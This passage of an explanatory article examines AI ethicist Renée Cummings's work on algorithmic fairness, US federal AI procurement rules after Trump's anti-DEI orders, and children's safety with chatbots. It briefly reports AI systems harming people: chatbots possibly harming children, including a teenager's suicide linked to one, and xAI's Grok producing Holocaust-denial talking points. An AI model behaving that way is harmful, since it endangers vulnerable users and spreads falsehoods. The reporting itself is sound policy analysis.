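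The selection rule is odd for a list meant to find hidden people, because Brookings chose the women partly for their "prominence outside the industry." Two have won MacArthur "genius" awards, and at least two had been on Time magazine's or Forbes' lists of leading people in AI. Eight of the 37 had a post at Brookings. The list would be most useful to reporters who had only ever called technology executives, since those with good contacts would already know most of the names.

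### Other posts, and the White House meeting

Several of Cummings's other affiliations have little public documentation. The Carnegie Council, a New York ethics organization, now lists her as a former adviser to its AI and Equality Initiative. Carnegie Council's *Renée Cummings* features only one work, the 2021 podcast in which she set out her case against risk scores. She is also a senior fellow at All Tech Is Human, a think tank. It says she belongs to the Forum's AI Governance Alliance and to an academic network at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, but doesn't describe any work for either.

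At Virginia she co-directs the university's part of the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of universities that promote teaching and research in public-interest technology. The field covers the design, study and governance of technology for public benefit, often with the communities affected. Her Brookings biography describes her research on police accountability as public-interest technology but doesn't name a project or course.

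Latanya Sweeney, who founded the Public Interest Tech Lab at Harvard, is a clearer example of what the field can do. Her research suggested that people with Black- or Hispanic-sounding names were more likely to be targets of predatory online advertising. She has also been chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, a US agency with legal powers to protect consumers. According to Brookings, the agency relied heavily on her work.

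Cummings told The Innovator that at a White House meeting on AI and equity, "we discussed how AI equity could help reduce the digital divide," the gap between people who have good access to technology and people who don't. In her account, this meant equitable data, training, AI literacy, support for entrepreneurs and a workforce ready to use AI. She did not mention audits, due process or any commitments by the officials.

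Literacy and skills are also much easier to agree on than audits. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (Turner Lee, 2025) notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan prioritizes both. That overlap can't be credited to the White House meeting, since almost everyone who writes about AI policy recommends more training.

### What an adviser can change

At Brookings in December 2024, the panel debated whether serving on advisory boards is worthwhile. Hewitt, who leads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had served on a Homeland Security advisory board alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman and the chief executive of Delta Air Lines. He said corporate members dominated the board, but he joined to reduce the harm it might otherwise cause. Radsch replied that advisers in that position are "little tiny peons sitting next to these giant thrones," and that harm reduction means taking as given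 the systems a few very rich companies have already built.

Radsch also questioned whether inclusion should always mean better data. Adding more Black faces to the training set makes facial recognition more accurate for Black people, but also more effective for watching them. Turner Lee answered that people who decline to improve such a system may still be subjected to it if they have no say over where it is used. Both points seem right, and together they are a problem for the view that diverse oversight acts as a check. An advisory panel can hold the conversation about police violence that Cummings wanted from the makers of facial recognition, but it has no power to block the product.

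Advisers do get access to people who can. In September 2025 Turner Lee, speaking for herself and not for Brookings, told a House subcommittee that humans must have oversight of automated decisions "which can be disclosed and audited." She cited a child welfare tool that disproportionately flagged Black families for neglect investigations. Social workers disagreed with its risk ratings about a third of the time, which they could do only because a person still reviewed the score.

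The Lab's work has come closest to official uptake in education. Kevin Johnstun of the US Department of Education attended the Lab's education workshop, and he told the Brookings audience about guides his department had issued for developers and school leaders. In these nonbinding guides, the department urges companies to design products with teachers from the start instead of showing a finished product to a focus group. Johnstun loosely connected the guides to the workshop but did not say that any of their content came from it.

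No law, standard or procurement rule is known to include the Lab's recommendations, though this kind of influence can be hard to see because officials rarely credit a workshop. Most of the recommendations, such as "institute governance frameworks", would also be hard to adopt because they are too general to write into a bill.

Hewitt's organization instead wrote model legislation itself. It would limit the data companies may collect and give them a duty of care, meaning they would have to take steps to prevent harm and answer for it if they failed. According to Hewitt, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts put most of it into a bill in 2024. The bill had not become law when Hewitt spoke, but it gave Congress something to vote on. He told the panel he hoped the Lab's ideas would also become proposals for what regulation must look like.

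Older laws have so far done more to change what companies do. In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company over automated lending models that allegedly disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. In November 2024, the tenant-screening company SafeRent Solutions settled a lawsuit for about $2.2 million after a Black woman was refused an apartment even though she had a housing voucher to help pay the rent.

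## US federal opposition to DEI and her arguments in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to close their DEI offices and end "equity-related" grants and contracts. The next day he ordered agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no DEI programs that break anti-discrimination law. He argued that DEI is itself illegal discrimination because it favors people by race or sex instead of merit. Opponents challenged both orders in court.

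Trump extended the policy to AI on July 23, 2025, with the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows agencies to buy only those large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles." The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

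The White House published its AI Action Plan the same day. The online edition of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the federal standards agency NIST, now opens with a notice that the plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026. The framework is voluntary, and deleting the term DEI might not change much, since the 2023 text also warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and lists fairness among the traits of a trustworthy system. NIST could keep both passages, or it could treat "inequitable" as a reference to DEI.

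None of this applies to a tool like COMPAS, which is not an LLM and which state courts and prisons buy for themselves. The administration also has not told agencies to ignore discrimination. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told them to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights" when they use AI (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025).

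### Does DEI make AI less accurate?

The best example in Trump's order is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. According to the order, its developers had trained it to put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. The complaint is fair, because a picture that shows the Founding Fathers as the wrong race gives the user false information, whatever the developers intended.

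The order's definition of DEI in AI goes well beyond such cases. It includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which almost any buyer would want a vendor to fix. But it also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" systemic racism and unconscious bias, which treats these concepts as faults even when they accurately describe a case. If a federal employee asks a chatbot why the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimated how ill Black patients were, an accurate answer has to mention that Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The truth-seeking principle requires that answer, but a cautious vendor could read the definition of DEI as a reason to avoid it.

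Critics of the order can reply that unequal error rates are failures of accuracy. Cummings came close to saying this in 2024, when she told Roanoke College students that AI's decisions about them might be neither fair nor accurate, according to Cardinal News' *If we want AI to work fairly* (2024).

The reply works well for facial recognition. A system that misidentifies Black faces far more often than white ones performs worse for Black people, and fixing it doesn't make it less accurate for anyone else. The reply also works for the health-care algorithm, which predicted costs well but was a poor measure of illness.

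It works less well for criminal risk scores. As the worked example showed, equalizing two groups' false positive rates without making the flags less reliable can mean catching far fewer reoffenders. That sacrifices accuracy for equal treatment, which is what Trump accuses DEI of doing. Someone may still accept that loss to keep innocent people out of jail, but they have to defend it on grounds of fairness.

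### From the order to the contracts

In December 2025, OMB told agencies how to carry out the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB renews them.

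Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, they can also ask about the model's hidden instructions, its red-team testing and the vendor's own bias tests. One test OMB suggests uses pairs of prompts on political topics to compare how the model treats each side.

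Much of this resembles the World Economic Forum council's list for companies, which also included red teams, user feedback and traceable models. The council was looking for unequal treatment and OMB mainly for political slant, but a vendor that tests its model and documents how it was trained will be better prepared for either.

The two approaches also share a weakness in that companies largely check themselves. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that OMB relies on vendors' own evaluations and doesn't require independent ones for LLMs. Her organization is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, where Cummings co-chairs an academic network. Hickok also points out that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable," although OMB does require the change before an agency extends a contract. The administration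 kept expanding the use of xAI's model Grok even after Hickok's organization and others complained that the model produced Holocaust-denial talking points.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further than OMB and then retreated. Its March 2026 draft contract clause named DEI as a prohibited dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that companies' demographic bias testing might be treated as ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require it. That would have directly conflicted with Cummings's recommendations, because auditing a system for discrimination requires comparing groups.

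Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies were still unhappy with a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause in August (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on October 19 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

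The Pentagon has kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that requires compliance with the White House directives and gives officials contract templates for enforcing the principles. A company that sells the same model to both buyers may therefore face an ideological test in its Pentagon contract and a milder clause in the other.

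Cummings's argument to companies in this period doesn't depend on the term DEI. The description of *The human impact of algorithmic systems*, a May 2025 episode of the AI at Scale podcast, credits her with the concept of "competitive vigilance." It doesn't define the term, but it describes understanding AI's effects on people as essential for innovation and leadership. She seems to mean that a company that watches closely for harm will do better than its rivals. This adds the prospect of commercial gain to her earlier warnings about lawsuits and lost reputation.

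GSA's clause gives some support to the idea that vigilance is an advantage. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases a model's bias or makes its answers less truthful, and a company that never checks its model for such changes can't comply. Grok's growing use in government is evidence against the idea, because vigilance is an advantage only when the buyer cares about the result.

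### From DEI to AI safety

In July 2026, Cummings returned to Pondering AI for its hundredth episode. She said the field had first talked about "diversity, equity, and inclusion and justice," then about responsible and trustworthy AI, and then about AI safety. In her view, it was "still talking a lot" without getting the responses it had hoped for, but she gave it an A for its work over the past five years, mostly for perseverance and attitude.

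She didn't say why the language had changed. Federal politics is a plausible reason but can't be the only one, since Trump himself signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in December 2020 and NIST built its 2023 framework around the same word. Cummings also still uses the older vocabulary. In the same interview she said "equity has got to be the center" and asked for algorithms that are "equitable and justice oriented."

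Her position on AI in criminal justice has become stricter. In 2021 she thought it had a major role to play. In UVA Data Points' podcast *The Future With AI* (June 2026), her colleague Mona Sloane asked what she would ban AI from doing, and Cummings named sentencing, parole, juvenile justice and "anything that really deals with due process." Other uses in prisons still interest her. She told Pondering AI that the technology might help someone imprisoned from 1984 to 2007 avoid coming out with their mind still in 1984.

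A ban would be simpler to enforce than an audit, and courts would no longer have to choose which of a tool's error rates to equalize. But judges would still have to guess who will reoffend, and their errors are harder to measure than a tool's.

The larger change is that Cummings has widened the group she wants to protect. Vulnerable groups used to mean "Black, Brown, and poor," she said, but "vulnerable communities in the world of AI means all of us." An algorithm can put someone at a disadvantage because of their age, gender, sexuality, location or type of work. This broader definition could win support from legislators who would never vote for a DEI bill but might vote for one that protects every job applicant from an unexplained rejection.

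The drawback is that people exposed to the same system can face very different risks. Almost anyone's photo can end up in a facial recognition search, but with some systems the risk of a false match has been much higher for Black and Asian people. An auditor who knows only that everyone is vulnerable also can't calculate an impact ratio, because there are no groups to compare.

Cummings doesn't take the idea that far. In the same answer, she warned about deploying AI in communities that are "already challenged, already vulnerable, already high needs," and she still says risk scores overestimate the danger posed by Black, Brown and poor defendants.

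Her wider definition works better for due process than for audits. Anyone facing an automated decision should be able to see the evidence and challenge it without first proving that they belong to a group the system tends to harm. But auditors have limited time, so they should start with the people most likely to be harmed.

### Who governs, and when

Cummings wants governance to be "dynamic, flexible, adaptable, inclusive." She told UVA Data Points that AI needs governance in real time, and admitted that governments rarely manage this. When Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, asked for an example of a traditional approach that fails, Cummings pointed to frameworks that experts keep publishing and the public has never heard of, a description that probably also fits the data equity framework from her own council.

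Adaptable rules can make due process harder to ensure. Cummings said that getting AI right may look different from one day to the next. But someone challenging a decision needs to know which rule applied when the system made it. Her proposed ban on AI in sentencing is a fixed rule, and it would be much weaker if officials could adapt it.

Her most practical suggestion is based on the idea that "every data decision is a governance decision." She asks her students to plan a trust pipeline and a governance pipeline alongside the data pipeline, the steps from collecting data to using it and beyond. At each step, the team has to answer questions about trust and governance as well as about the data. She didn't list the questions, but they might have helped the developers of the health-care algorithm when they chose to predict cost. The developers could have asked whether patients would accept past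 spending as a measure of how ill they were, which is a question of trust, and who had approved that choice and who would answer for it if it was wrong, which are questions of governance.

Such checks are easiest at that stage, before a hospital has relied on any scores. They do little good unless someone has the power to halt the data pipeline when the answers are bad, and Cummings didn't say who should have it.

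Cummings complained about meetings where "everyone in the room is an AI ethicist" and called for including more young people, members of the public and data workers, some of whom damage their mental health sifting through toxic content. Meeting organizers still choose which young people to invite, and they can easily pick the agreeable ones.

Sloane described one way around this on UVA Data Points. She and colleagues at the university are planning a student technology council that would advise on digital systems, purchasing and data governance. Students would elect its members, so the administration would not choose them. But the council's advice would not be binding, so the administration could still buy a system that every member opposed.

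Nevala asked Cummings how ordinary people could get "the power to decide." Cummings replied, "I think we cannot level the playing field." She said people had given away their data on social media before they understood its value and would never catch up. She hopes public conversation, legislation and the courts will bring change, but her answer doesn't offer a way to make companies listen to her call for inclusion.

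### Children, chatbots and toy safety

Courts are already hearing cases about children whom chatbots may have harmed, and Cummings expects these to bring some of the change she wants. She has started a campaign on the subject called AWARE. The episode notes for Pondering AI give its full name as "algorithmic awareness and responsible engagement," but Cummings called it "algorithmic wellness and responsible engagement." Hers is probably right, since its initials spell AWARE.

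The campaign treats children's attachment to chatbots as a public health problem. It aims to teach young people what healthy engagement looks like and to show parents what their children are doing online. Cummings compares giving a 10-year-old a phone in the bedroom to dropping the child off at a nightclub. She worries that chatbots win children's confidence and lead them to expect relationships without friction. There seems to be no public list of the campaign's partners, activities or results.

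The evidence of harm is still limited. At a May 2026 event (transcript in Brookings, 2026), a speaker described "early evidence of actual risks" to children's cognitive, social and emotional development from chatbots not designed for them. Cummings said that one teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot is enough to convince her that something must be done. One death is a good reason to investigate a product, but it may not show which change would prevent another.

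Protection also has drawbacks. Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner argue in *How should we approach chatbots' mental health and privacy concerns?* (2026) that any response must also consider users' privacy and problems that begin offline. For example, a company that has to treat children differently must first find out who is a child, which could mean collecting identity documents from everyone. Cummings worries about how much data companies already hold, so she would have reason to dislike this.

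She also suggests that lawmakers revisit a toy safety law, saying, "We childproofed the home, but we never childproof the algorithm." She dated the law, a little uncertainly, to 1969, and evidently means that year's Child Protection and Toy Safety Act, which let the federal government ban toys with electrical, mechanical or heat hazards.

The comparison is useful because a toy regulator considers whether a product is dangerous, regardless of whether its maker meant any harm. In *Stranger Danger in the Age of AI*, a UVA School of Data Science interview about her panels at Davos in 2026, Cummings said that courts are still working out how to prove intent or responsibility when AI causes harm. A product safety law could remove the need to prove intent.

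It would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a rattle, however, because a chatbot answers each child differently and may change with an update after an inspector has approved it. A regulator would have to keep testing the chatbot, so Cummings's call for real-time governance makes good sense here.

Her examples from the history of product safety also complicate her claim that "awareness is the first form of protection." She recalled children's pajamas made from flammable fabric, which became safer because the government set standards for the fabric, so parents didn't have to learn to test it. Another of her examples, the warning printed on plastic bags, is closer to what AWARE offers.

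In the Davos interview, she went beyond awareness and called for companies to have a duty to warn users about risks and a duty of care, which would make them accountable for how their systems behave. She also wants them to put children's development ahead of time spent on the product. These demands are closer to the toy law than AWARE is, and would probably protect more children because they don't depend on every parent paying attention.

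### What she has said about superintelligence

Cummings has said little about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She told UVA Data Points that she was having "a lot of conversations" about it and what it should look like in terms of ethics and governance. A month later she told Pondering AI that the field was still trying to figure out what superintelligence would look like.

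The dangers Cummings describes come mostly from systems already in use, while many AI safety researchers worry mainly about more powerful ones. When Nevala brought up the hype about human-level AI, Cummings agreed that hype often leads to harm and turned to police use of facial recognition and license plate readers. In the two interviews, she did not predict when superintelligence would arrive, say whether anyone should build it, or discuss people losing control of it.

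The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* takes a firm position on the question Cummings leaves open. It demands that nobody develop superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public supports it. The condition about public support is close to Cummings's view that the public should have a say. A prohibition is harder to reconcile with her comment to UVA Data Points that "we could accelerate with this technology cautiously."
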